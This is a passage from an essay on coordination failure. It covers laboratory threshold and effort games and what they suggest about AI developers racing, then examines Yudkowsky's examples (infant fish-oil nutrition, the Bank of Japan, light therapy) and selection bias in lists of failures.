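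The fact that companies are racing now doesn't settle the question either, since the firms in the example race at a hazard of 0.05 and may also race at 0.2. Their response to a binding agreement to slow down would be more informative, because they would reject it at 0.05 but accept it at 0.2. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in January 2026 that they would prefer to slow down if everyone else did, which, if sincere, puts them above the lower cutoff.

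## Laboratory experiments: groups that know the danger

When rivals would all gain from restraint but none wants to hold back alone, in theory they can reach either a good outcome or a bad one. Experimenters can observe which outcome people reach. They set the payoffs, explain them to everyone and pay in real money, so a group that fails does so even though its members know the problem and the remedy.

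### Why large groups end up at the bottom

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), groups of 14 to 16 students played a game about teamwork. In each round, everyone silently chose an effort level from 1 to 7. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30. If everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. Someone who chose 7 while another player chose 1 earned only $0.10.

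A player deciding between 7 and 1 should choose 7 if she thinks there is more than a 50% chance that everyone else will. If she has one partner, she only needs to think that partner more than 50% likely to choose 7, but if there are 14 others who decide independently, she must think each of them about 95% likely to do so.

Efforts varied widely at first and then fell. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that 72% of players had reached the lowest effort by the tenth round. Some of the same students later played in pairs. When they kept the same partner, 90% of players reached the highest effort within seven rounds, although they had just watched a large group fail. There was no clear trend when partners changed every round, so small groups helped most when people could build trust in a particular partner.

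Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004) noted that the 1990 conclusion rests on only seven independent observations. But the effect of group size has held up in later work. Di Girolamo (2015) found that groups of three coordinated better than groups of six, and cited several earlier experiments with similar results.

### Saving towards a shared target

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) gave €40 to each player in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120, all members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing the rest of their money, and they knew the size of that risk from the start. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it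 was 10%.

Some of the groups that failed had no financial reason to save. Paying a fair share left a player with €20. If nobody paid, each player could expect to keep an average of €36 at a 10% risk and €20 at a 50% risk. At a 90% risk, each could expect only €4, and half the groups still failed. A threat does not always increase cooperation. *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues, 2024) found no effect in online games about contributing to a public good.

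Milinski's players could not talk to each other. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a version of his experiment with groups of 3, 7 and 11, in which even very limited communication helped. The researcher Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on Milinski's experiment, told the news agency IPS that the groups that failed could learn to do better if they played again. But the large groups in the effort game got worse with practice.

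### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Milinski's groups knew exactly how much they had to save. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when groups don't know this. They put 400 students into groups of ten and gave each player €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned each member €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15 from a separate fund. Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

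When the threshold was 150 chips and everybody knew it, a fair share of 15 chips cost €6. If the others bought their share, a player who bought none would push the group below the threshold and lose €15, so buying was worthwhile. Eight of ten groups reached the threshold. Uncertainty about the damage did not reduce success, as all ten groups reached the threshold when the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20.

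Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was a random number between 100 and 200. Groups bought 77 chips on average instead of 151. Nine of the ten groups were certain to fail, and the other had a 93% chance of failing.

This happened because no single chip was likely to be decisive any more. Between 100 and 200 chips, each additional chip raised the group's chance of avoiding the loss by one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to the buyer, and with the usual return of €0.05 she got €0.20 for a chip that cost €1. The ten players together gained €2 from it, so the unknown threshold had turned a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

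The students also broke their pledges more often when the threshold was unknown. They proposed a higher total for the group, 166 on average, but 82% bought fewer chips than they had pledged, whereas 98% of those who knew the threshold bought at least as many as they had pledged. Many said afterwards that they had chosen their proposals to encourage others to contribute.

In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. If the possible thresholds span a range of R chips, an expensive chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which exceeds its €1 price only if R is below about 15.8.

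| Possible thresholds | Worth of a €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to be safe | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150, known | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the 145-to-155 condition each had at least a 30% chance of being safe. In the 140-to-160 condition, every group failed.

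### Later tests of the threshold effect

Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, ran a very similar game in Vienna and did not find the collapse. Six of ten groups reached a known threshold of 150. When groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, their average chance of reaching it was 50%. When the range was 140 to 160, it was 74%. The result for the narrow range fits the theory, because expensive tokens cost only €0.50 in Vienna and each was worth about €0.80 to its buyer. The theory doesn't explain the result for the wide range, where people bought plenty of expensive tokens even though each was still worth only €0.20 to its buyer.

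Players in Vienna mostly kept their pledges. They had no practice rounds, while Barrett and Dannenberg's students had played five and seen how other people behaved. Carlsson and colleagues suggest this difference as a possible explanation but find it unclear why practice would matter so much. If it does matter, the earlier experiments may be the better guide to how governments or companies act when they have already seen each other break promises.

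Carlsson and colleagues also tested a "weakest link" version, in which a group was safe only if every member reached the threshold. When members knew the threshold was 15 tokens, nine of ten groups succeeded. When it was uncertain, somewhere between 10 and 20, the average chance of success was 15%. Most people still gave at least 15, but 5% gave nothing, and the others could not make up for them. If one person in twenty gives nothing, about 40% of groups of ten will include at least one such person. The danger from AI may resemble this version more than the original, since one reckless developer might cause a disaster however careful the others are.

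Two experiments with repeated contributions complicate the picture further. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play Milinski's game in groups of six. Nine of ten groups paid in at least $120 when they knew this was the threshold, compared with three of ten when it could be anything from $0 to $240. The groups facing this uncertainty still cooperated well, but they accepted a risk. They paid in $101 on average, close to the best total of about $107, beyond which more safety cost more than it was worth. Purely self-interested players would have settled at a total of about $11.

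Halfway through, some groups learned that the threshold lay in a narrower range. Seven of ten groups reached $120 after hearing that it was between $108 and $132, but only four did after hearing that it was between $84 and $156. With so few groups, even the rise from three to seven could be due to chance.

Warnings helped less when they showed that the threshold was near the top of the expected range. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026), 750 people played online in groups of five. Some groups knew at first only that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was between 145 and 155. They contributed much more from then on, but only 36% reached 150, compared with 28% of groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the beginning. A group that had contributed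 60 tokens by the halfway point needed another 90 and could add at most 100. Even among groups that knew from the start that they needed 150, only 64% succeeded, while every group with a known threshold of 100 did.

### Escaping a bad equilibrium

Van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of effort, and by the fifth round 96% of players chose the highest effort level. When they restored the cost, 84% of players were choosing the lowest level within five rounds.

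Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, had more success with groups of four. Players acted as employees whose bonus depended on whoever worked least, and most groups got stuck at low effort. The experimenters then raised the bonus. At the original rate of 6 points per hour, working more paid off only for someone at least 83% sure that the other three would do so too. A rate of 8 lowered this threshold to 63%, and a rate of 14 lowered it to 36%. Effort rose, but large bonus increases worked no better than small ones, and most groups that had improved kept working hard after the bonus fell again. One explanation is that the increase mattered mainly as a signal, because everybody saw it and expected the others to respond.

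*Best practices in replication* examines an earlier finding that players coordinate better in the effort game if they first solve a problem together in an online chat. The finding did not replicate. Economists have also run laboratory tests of assurance contracts, which address the fear of moving alone more directly.

A determined minority can sometimes move everyone else. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) paid people in online groups of 20 to 30 to agree on a name for a face with changing partners. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. Confederates who made up less than about 25% of the group persuaded hardly anyone, but larger minorities usually won over most of the group. The new name was as good as the old one, so people who switched risked only a mismatch,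 whereas an AI company that slows down gives up much more.

Correcting a false belief may be enough if people already want the change, as in Kuran's model of hidden preferences. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) surveyed young married men in Riyadh. The great majority supported women's right to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many other men did. Among men who learned the true figure for their group, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. Months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives, but the difference in employment was too small to be conclusive.

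Researchers have begun to run such games with AI agents. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues had language models share a fishing lake that would collapse if they took too much. Most models overfished, and even the best model preserved the lake in only slightly more than half of its runs. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeated the naming game with language models and found that committed minorities could also overturn a convention. These experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026, and they provide little evidence about the people who run AI companies.

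### From students to states and companies

Students who risk losing €15 in an afternoon are a poor model for governments facing a catastrophe. States can inspect each other, punish cheats and negotiate for years, which most of these games did not allow. In some ways, though, the students' task was easier. They had equal resources, and they all accepted the experimenter's account of the danger. They also knew the odds, as *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out about earlier threshold experiments, whereas nobody can give reliable odds for a new technology.

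The experiments are better at showing which conditions matter than at predicting how often real institutions will fail. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that it is extremely difficult to match the numbers in such a game to real climate negotiations. Longer games may not solve this problem either. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) found that collective risk promoted cooperation. Vriens and colleagues (2024) then compared long-term experiments from before and after COVID-19 arrived, and found that contributions and success rates had hardly changed.

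The threshold result matters for AI because nobody knows how far capability can get ahead of safety research before a disaster becomes likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, both firms know this point. When developers don't know it, one that delays a new system for a month bears the whole loss and makes the world safer by some small, unknown amount. It could sincerely call the danger catastrophic, propose that the industry slow down, and still do less than it had pledged, as many of Barrett and Dannenberg's students did.

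But in their formula, the range of uncertainty that cooperation can survive grows in proportion to the potential loss. If each student had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, an expensive chip would have been worth €1.55 to its buyer even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. People who expect to die in a disaster stand to lose far more than a few months' lead, so an unknown threshold need not stop them from cooperating. The uncertainty is a greater obstacle if those in charge doubt the danger or count only their company's lost profits.

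Better tests of AI systems could reduce the uncertainty, but perhaps not by enough or in time. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties that work wherever the threshold lies, such as the trade restrictions that the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals imposed on countries outside the treaty.

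## Case reports: the examples that made the argument known

Players in a laboratory game know the stakes because the experimenter tells them, but outside the laboratory people first have to find out whether there is a problem and whether the proposed remedy works. Yudkowsky's three best-known examples are an intravenous formula that harmed infants, Japan's monetary policy and lamps for winter depression. He used them to argue both that institutions had failed and that an outsider could tell. These claims need separate evidence, because an institution can fail in ways no outsider could have spotted, and an outsider can be right by luck.

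### Intravenous fat for infants

Some newborns, many of them premature, cannot absorb enough food through the gut to survive. Hospitals feed them through a vein, a method called parenteral nutrition. For decades, the fat in American formulas came from soybean oil, mostly in a product called Intralipid. Intravenous feeding can damage the liver. An early sign is cholestasis, in which bile flows poorly and bilirubin, a pigment the liver normally removes, builds up in the blood. According to *The Use of Fish Oil Lipid Emulsion*, a 2012 review by doctors in Boston, up to 60% of infants on prolonged intravenous feeding develop liver disease. About 15% of patients with cholestasis progress towards liver failure, and nearly all of those die without a transplant.

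European hospitals had an alternative called Omegaven, a fish-oil product made by the German company Fresenius. Yudkowsky attributed the harm to the soybean oil in the original formula, which had too much omega-6 and too little of the omega-3 fats that infants need. He said the formula's designers had treated all fat as one substance. He quoted figures from a popular health book. Of 42 infants who switched to fish oil after their livers were damaged, three died and one needed a transplant (10% combined). Of 49 on soybean oil, twelve died and six needed transplants (37%).

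Yudkowsky blamed several sets of incentives. Scientists earn little credit for a large study that confirms someone else's finding, so nobody ran one. A doctor who used an unapproved formula could lose their job, and a hospital that kept the doctor on could be sued. Parents and voters mostly did not know about the problem, and those who did could not make their warnings stand out. He advised philanthropists against just paying for a bigger study, since the other obstacles would remain.

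### Who knew, and when

Kathleen Gura, a pharmacist at Boston Children's Hospital, gave a fuller history in a speech accepting an award for her work on Omegaven. The blogger Scott Alexander retold it in *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story* to argue against the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell, while another blogger, Kevin Drum, used it in *A 3-part story about short bowel syndrome and the FDA* to defend the agency.

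In 2002, Gura needed intravenous fat for a patient with a soy allergy and learned of Omegaven from a colleague with European contacts. The FDA allowed her to import it within 48 hours. She gave the leftovers to a researcher testing formulas on mice, and the mice that received it did not develop liver disease. Other doctors told her that everyone knew fat was not the cause, because patients got the disease with or without it. Her team sent out almost 20 grant proposals and received the same answer each time, and Fresenius did not want to sponsor the research either. In 2004, a surgeon with a dying patient asked to try Omegaven anyway, and the baby recovered. Drum adds that the team received about a dozen rejections before the journal *Pediatrics* published its results in 2006.

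The Wall Street Journal put the doctors' dispute with Fresenius on its front page in November 2006. Commentators disagreed about whom to blame. Mises Wire's *FDA Requirements Block Effective Treatment* blamed the cost of getting a drug approved. Health Business Group's *The value of private funds for drug research* (2006) noted that Fresenius preferred to launch a newer product it was developing and was happy to keep selling Intralipid in the meantime. Gura's team began a press campaign to change the company's mind, but the company did not apply for approval until 2012. The FDA approved Omegaven in July 2018.

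Yudkowsky is wrong that only one American hospital could provide the fish-oil formula, Omegaven, in 2012. Texas Children's (2018) reports that it and Boston Children's had given Omegaven to newborns for over a decade under compassionate-use rules, which allow unapproved drugs for patients with no good alternative. *New drug helps reverse liver damage in preemies* (Texas Medical Center, 2018) reports that Texas Children's had treated nearly 300 babies by the time the drug was approved. It was still very hard to get. Pharmacists at University Health System needed a special veterinary licence to import it, and the hospital provided it free because the FDA had not approved it.

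Drum argues that the FDA was one of the few bodies that helped. It granted emergency permissions, suggested that Gura apply for a regular one, and steered Fresenius away from an application that would have limited how doctors could use the product. The agency's review took six years, and funders, journals, sceptical doctors and the manufacturer caused the earlier delay.

Alexander agreed that the officials had behaved well, and corrected several details of his original story. But in *Contra Drum on the Fish Oil Story* he argued that the approval requirement itself caused the delay. He imagined a board that had to approve every news story, in a process that took ten years and cost $100 million. The board's staff might all do their jobs well, and a reporter who discovered lead in a city's water might be grateful for their help with the forms, but children would keep drinking the water in the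 meantime. Similarly, Fresenius would have had less reason to hold back a cheap product for a rare disease if approval had also been cheap.

The analogy holds only if the reporter is right about the lead. Regulators demand trials because enthusiastic doctors are often wrong about new treatments, so the case against the delay depends partly on how strong the evidence for Omegaven was.

### What the trials could show

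The evidence was still weak when the FDA approved Omegaven, a fish oil emulsion. The US label, *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, describes two studies, each at a single hospital. Neither assigned infants to treatments at random. Doctors gave Omegaven to new patients and used hospital records to compare them with earlier patients on soybean oil. For the main analysis, the researchers matched 82 infants on Omegaven with 41 earlier patients who had similar bilirubin levels and ages.

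| | Fish oil (82 infants) | Soybean oil (41 earlier patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fat per kg of body weight per day | 1 g | 3 g |
| Median time on treatment | 2.7 months | 3.6 months |
| No longer needed intravenous feeding by the end | 63% | 59% |
| Median time until then | About 15 weeks | About 15 weeks |

The two groups also grew at similar rates. Bilirubin returned to a safer level after a median of about 5.7 weeks on fish oil, but the FDA gives no matching figure for soybean oil. Among all 189 children who received Omegaven in the two studies, 13% died and 5% had a liver transplant. Yudkowsky quoted death rates of 7% for infants on fish oil and 24% for those on soybean oil. Fish oil may well have saved lives, but the death rate in the larger group makes the difference look smaller.

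Comparing new patients with old records is risky because care of premature infants may have improved in the meantime. The two groups also received different amounts of fat, and *A Retrospective Analysis of the Effect of Combination of Pure Fish Oil*, a study of children on long-term intravenous feeding, suggests that the lower dose could explain part of the American results. The review *Intravenous Lipid Emulsions in the Prevention and Treatment of Liver Disease* lends this some support, noting that bilirubin can return to normal if doctors simply stop giving soybean oil for a while. But infants then grow poorly and run short of essential fats, whereas those on Omegaven kept growing.

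The FDA approved Omegaven only as a source of calories and fatty acids for children who already had cholestasis. The agency explained in AAP News' *FDA OKs first injectable fish oil triglyceride emulsion for parenteral nutrition* (2018) that the studies could not show that it was better than soybean oil, or even that it was no worse. But they did show that infants grew normally on it, and fat is known to supply calories. The FDA also warns that nobody has shown that Omegaven prevents cholestasis, or that its balance of omega-6 and omega-3 fats, which was central to Yudkowsky's account, explains the results.

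Later evidence is mixed. Costa, Iannotta and colleagues (2018), in *Fish oil-based lipid emulsion in the treatment of parenteral nutrition-associated cholestasis*, compared 26 very premature infants in Italy who switched to fish oil with 30 earlier patients who stayed on soybean oil. Cholestasis took 45 days to clear in the first group and 43 in the second. The study was small and relied on old records, and many other studies have reported a benefit. Alexander quotes UpToDate, a reference work many doctors consult, which suggests switching to fish oil when an infant's liver disease is getting worse.

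A trial in Hong Kong could have helped, but it ended early, and the two bloggers give different reasons. Drum says the researchers stopped it because the infants on Omegaven were so obviously doing better. Alexander says parents worked out which formula their babies were getting and demanded fish oil. The early end would be evidence that the treatment worked only if Drum's account is right, since the parents' demands show just that they believed it did.

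Hospitals have since gained other options. Some formulas mix soybean oil with fish and other oils, and the FDA's *NDA/BLA Multi-disciplinary Review and Evaluation* recommended extending the use of one of these to children. Doctors have also tried switching newborns who develop cholestasis on a mixture to pure fish oil, as in the pilot study *Exclusive Fish Oil Lipid Emulsion Rescue Strategy Improves Cholestasis in Neonates*. The best option may be neither of the two products in Yudkowsky's story.

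### A stuck system or reasonable doubt?

Doctors who doubted Gura in 2004 had good reason to, since she had results from mice and a single recovered baby. In *Fish oil-based lipid emulsion*, Bharadwaj, Gohel and colleagues (2015) still found no consensus on how to manage this kind of liver disease. It is harder to excuse how little anyone did to settle the question. A randomised trial would have been easiest in the first few years, before the Boston doctors were convinced, but nobody would pay for one of any size. Once convinced, they thought it unethical to give some babies soybean oil for comparison. The question went unsettled for roughly the reasons Yudkowsky gave.

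The long wait for approval did not produce the missing evidence either. The FDA held a workshop on intravenous fats in October 2013, recorded in *Proceedings From FDA/A.S.P.E.N. Public Workshop* (2014). Donna Griebel, an FDA official, asked there whether it was enough to know that a product contained calories and fatty acids. Randall O'Reilly, whose son had developed cirrhosis on soybean oil and recovered on Omegaven, replied that these products were basically food and that the FDA should ask for less proof. He presented a survey of 99 patients in which the fish-oil users did far better, although the people who answer such a survey are unlikely to be typical. In 2018, the agency approved Omegaven largely because it was adequate food. It might have reached that decision years earlier if Fresenius had applied sooner and the agency had settled on that standard. (O'Reilly had meanwhile moved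 his son to a half-and-half mixture of fish and soybean oil after hearing the other speakers, and thought he was doing better still.)

It is uncertain how many deaths and transplants the delay caused. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that about 1,000 American infants a year are born with short bowel syndrome and that two-thirds of them develop this liver disease. If fish oil really cut the rate of death or transplant from 37% to 10%, universal use would have spared about 180 infants a year, or nearly 1,100 during the FDA's six-year review. The true figure must be lower because hundreds of infants got Omegaven anyway, and it would be much lower if better general care explains most of the difference.

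The case supports the claim that the system failed, at least in leaving an important and answerable question open for more than a decade. It gives weaker support to the claim that an outsider could tell. Yudkowsky and Alexander backed a product that regulators later approved and many specialists now use, but Yudkowsky was wrong about how many hospitals had it and too sure of the chemistry, and Alexander at first got much of the history wrong. Insiders made the discovery. They also got further than the book's model would suggest. A small group at one hospital eventually overcame reluctant funders, journals and a manufacturer, though it took them 16 years from the first patient.

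### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's second example is the Bank of Japan, where a committee of experts makes decisions that affect the whole economy. Japan had grown slowly for years while its prices barely rose, and he thought the bank was creating too little money. The theory behind this depends on wages adjusting slowly. If people spend less, companies take in less money but still owe their workers the same wages, so they cut jobs and produce less. A central bank can reverse this by creating money and buying bonds with it, which encourages spending. Once wages and prices have caught up, creating more money only makes prices rise further.

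Yudkowsky had picked up this diagnosis from economics bloggers, especially the economist Scott Sumner. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he recalls a friend asking how he could know it was right, given that Japan also had an ageing population, few women in paid work and heavy regulation. Yudkowsky answered that the Bank's governors, unlike traders, don't have their own money at stake in their decisions. It did not surprise him that they could forgo trillions of dollars of growth despite criticism from eminent economists and pressure from the government to change.

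The Bank changed course in 2013, after Shinzo Abe, who had campaigned on monetary policy, became prime minister. Its new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reported that real GDP (output adjusted for price changes), which had been falling, immediately grew by 2.3%. He took this as proof that a lack of money had kept the economy that far below capacity.

Matthew Barnett checked this against official data in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023). Real GDP had not been falling before 2013, apart from the drop in the global recession of 2008–09. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, but Barnett could see no change in the longer trend after Kuroda took over. Unemployment was already falling, and the share of working-age people in the labour force rose only a little faster than before. The Bank did not meet its 2% inflation target on a lasting basis before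 2022. Prices jumped in April 2014, but almost certainly because the government had raised the sales tax.

Barnett objected that Yudkowsky had used the episode to show that he could know better than the experts, and had misread the result. Barnett did not think the Bank had been wrong to create more money.

Sumner, the economist Yudkowsky had relied on, partly agreed with both of them. He called "trillions of dollars" excessive, because extra money does not raise output in the long run. But he thought that Kuroda's policy had helped for a time. Share prices had risen as if investors expected more growth, and unemployment fell well below its level in the boom of the mid-2000s. Growth also held up better after the 2014 tax rise than after a similar one in the 1990s. Since Japan's working-age population was growing more slowly than before, keeping to the old trend was an achievement. Sumner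 thought Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong.

Japan's GDP was about $5 trillion in 2013, so an economy running 2.3% below capacity would lose about $115 billion a year. At that rate, it would take almost nine years to lose $1 trillion and more than 17 to lose $2 trillion. In the theory, the loss occurs because wages have not yet adjusted, so the explanation becomes less plausible the longer that adjustment is assumed to take. A serious mistake that cost hundreds of billions of dollars would fit both the theory and the data better.

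Some of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the events after 2013 did not test the policy, because the Bank created a lot of money but not enough to get prices rising. Barnett answered that if tight money had been costing Japan trillions, even a partial remedy should have had a visible effect. From 2013 to 2017, total spending grew by about 2% a year and real output by about 1%. Either way, Yudkowsky had no grounds for saying that events had confirmed his view, because the Bank either never carried out the policy or carried it out without producing the promised surge in growth.

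### Stable prices as an equilibrium

The Bank has since conceded that its policy after 2013 fell short. In December 2024 it published a review of 25 years of monetary policy. The economist Kotaro Tsuru, who contributed a commentary to the review, discussed its findings in *The 2% Price Stability Goal Was Too Challenging* (2025). The Bank had hoped that a large, well-publicized increase in money would persuade people to expect inflation. It found that the Japanese mostly base their expectations on experience, and in their experience prices and wages stayed the same.

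Tsuru argues that static prices and wages were a Nash equilibrium. A company that raises its prices while its competitors keep theirs loses customers. A union that demands higher pay puts its members' jobs at risk, because the employer cannot raise prices to cover the cost. Since the early 2000s, unions and managers had settled on protecting jobs instead of raising base pay, while companies competed by cutting costs and then prices, and each year without increases gave everyone more reason to expect another.

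Tsuru's account is close to Yudkowsky's general theory but does not fit Yudkowsky's account of Japan. Yudkowsky blamed a committee that had the power to fix the problem but no personal reason to. In Tsuru's account, the Bank tried hard but could not change the behavior of millions of companies and workers, who were each responding sensibly to what the others did. On this account, an outsider who told the Bank to print more money would have been addressing the wrong part of the problem, unless a much larger stimulus could have changed what people expected.

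Prices started to rise in 2022, and by the end of 2024 the Bank saw companies becoming more willing to raise prices and wages. Tsuru doubts the old equilibrium has ended. He saw no clear change in how companies compete or bargain with their workers, so they may simply have been reacting to inflation, much of which came from outside shocks.

Tsuru also doubts that 2% inflation was worth pursuing and would have preferred a 1% target. Wages can outpace prices for long only if workers produce more, which a central bank cannot bring about. Japan's ruling party lost seats in the 2024 election, as governing parties did in other large countries, and he takes this as a sign of how much people suffered from rising prices. If he is right, most Japanese may not have wanted the equilibrium the Bank was aiming for, and the old one may not have been inadequate in Yudkowsky's sense.

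The Japanese case moderately supports the claim that the system failed. Sumner, several eminent economists and even Barnett think the Bank should have created more money, though they disagree about how much difference it would have made. But the system partly corrected itself when voters elected a government that promised a new policy and the Bank adopted it. As for whether an outsider could tell, Yudkowsky probably picked the better side of a dispute among economists. He then misjudged the size of the problem and misread the evidence that was supposed to vindicate him, the kind of mistake his friend had warned him about.

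### Brighter lamps for winter depression

The third example, a much smaller one, concerns Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, who had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns every winter. She had tried the usual treatment, sitting in front of a bright lightbox, for an hour a day without success, but a stay in sunny Chile did help. Yudkowsky concluded that she might need far more light than a lightbox provides, so he hung 65 LED bulbs in the living room and another 65 in her bedroom, for about $600. He had found no published study of the idea, but did not take this as evidence against it.

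Yudkowsky reports in *Inadequacy and Modesty* that her symptoms mostly disappeared in the winter of 2015. They partly returned the following winter, when she spent most of her time under fewer lamps. This would be expected if more light works better, but it could also have happened if her depression varied from year to year, or if the hope of a cure lifted her mood at first. The bedroom lamps came on at 7:30 every morning before she woke, so the timing may have mattered as much as the brightness. We can't separate these explanations using one patient who knows what treatment she is getting. A trial would have to randomly assign many patients to bright rooms or ordinary lightboxes. Yudkowsky said he would be moderately surprised if the lamps worked reliably, and he recommended trying them only for severe cases that other treatments had not helped.

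The example is weak evidence that medicine had failed. Yudkowsky found no study of brighter light, but one reader of the chapter pointed out that researchers may have done one that he missed. The same reader was not surprised that a home-made remedy would fail to reach family doctors, since nobody can patent a room full of light bulbs. Another reader quoted FDA researchers who had found that companies often fail to win approval for a drug because they never worked out the best dose. That finding makes it more believable that nobody had properly tested a larger dose of light, but it is not evidence about light therapy.

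The lamps better support a modest version of the claim that an outsider could tell. Yudkowsky only had to judge that the idea was worth $600 and some trouble, which didn't require knowing more than psychiatrists about depression in general. He could take the bulbs down if it failed, and for someone as ill as his wife, even a 10% chance of success would have made it worth trying. Parents choosing an intravenous formula take a much greater risk, and a central bank imposes its experiment on everyone in the country.

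## What a list of failures can and cannot prove

Yudkowsky chose the infant formula, the Bank of Japan and the lamps because he thought something had gone wrong in each case. Critics object that cases chosen this way can't show how often things go wrong. This is selection bias, the error of including cases in a sample because of the outcome they are meant to demonstrate. The objection would hold even if every detail were correct.

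Suppose a society knows of 10,000 problems it could fix, and we want to know whether it neglects 2% of them or 40%. A writer looking for striking failures would have 200 to choose from in the first case and 4,000 in the second, and could fill a list of fifty in either. A reader who thought the two rates equally likely before seeing the list should still think so afterwards. Twenty problems drawn at random would be far more useful for telling which rate is right.

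| | 2% neglected | 40% neglected |
|---|---|---|
| Can a writer list fifty failures? | Yes | Yes |
| Average number of neglected problems in a random twenty | 0.4 | 8 |
| Chance that a random twenty includes at least three | 0.7% | 99.6% |

A sample of twenty is still too small to measure the rate precisely. If eight of the twenty were neglected, the true share could plausibly be from about 19% to 64%.

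The list of fifty would also become informative if its author reported how many problems she had looked at to fill it. If she went through problems in random order, she would have to look at about 2,500 to find fifty failures in the better society, and about 125 in the worse one. Yudkowsky gave no such count, and neither did Alexander for his fourteen examples in "Meditations on Moloch".

Yudkowsky's choice of the infant formula is an example of this. In a passage quoted in Alexander's *Book Review*, he says he used to cite infections from central lines, the tubes through which hospitals deliver fluids into a large vein. These infections killed 60,000 American patients a year, although enforcing a five-item checklist cut them by half or more. In 2015 he discovered that hospitals had begun to take such precautions and that infections had fallen by 43%, so he switched to a problem that was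 still unsolved. It is reasonable for a writer to want a current example, but a list updated this way will always consist of unsolved problems, however good society is at solving them.

### Disasters that did not happen

Failures attract more coverage than routine successes, so even someone who isn't looking for failures will see a disproportionate number of them. Suppose journalists and bloggers write about half of all neglected problems but only 1% of solved ones. The better society would then have 100 stories about neglect and 98 about success. Someone who read these stories at random would conclude that the society neglects about half of its problems, when it actually neglects 2%.

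Some successes give people nothing to report. If engineers repair a dam before it breaks, there is no disaster, and the repair may look like a waste of money.

People can make a similar mistake about future disasters. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, gave two reasons why they underestimate how hard others will work to avert one. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. The other is that people confuse forecasts, which describe what will probably happen, with warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts. Someone who wants action has a motive to blur the two, because a warning about what would happen if nobody acted is easy to ignore when everyone expects at least some action.

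The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* discusses the difficulty this creates for forecasters. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if nobody worries about it, and each percentage point in a widely believed forecast prompts enough work to cut the risk by half a point. A forecast of 60% would then reduce the risk to 30%, while a forecast of zero would leave it at 60%. As one reader pointed out, there is usually some forecast that stays accurate after people react to it. In this example it is 40%, which prompts enough work to cut the risk by 20 points, to 40%.

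The essay recommends conditional forecasts instead, such as 60% if governments do nothing and 20% if they regulate strictly. It suggests that people who have thought hard about AI disagree so much about its dangers partly because they assume different responses without saying so.

Schubert presented sleepwalk bias as only one reason to worry somewhat less about threats to humanity's survival, and accepted that other reasons might outweigh it. People who study such threats may already have corrected for the bias, or overcorrected. Hopeful forecasts can also be self-defeating if they encourage people to relax.

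He also listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely: the disaster arrives too fast or is hard to see coming, voters have more pressing concerns, the parties are in conflict or each wait for the others to act, or the problem is technically harder than it first seemed. Schubert mentioned advanced AI as a possible example of a danger that is hard to see coming. The rivalry between AI developers is a second reason to expect sleepwalking.

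Schubert's evidence has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's, because he also chose his examples by their outcome. They include the year-2000 computer bug and Karl Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution. One reader responded with the First World War, which diplomats had more than a month to prevent, and the financial crisis of 2008. Another doubted that many of the supposedly averted disasters were ever going to happen. Schubert replied that he had never denied that sleepwalking happens, and only claimed that people overestimate how often it does. Trading examples could not show how often it happens.

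### What survivors cannot see

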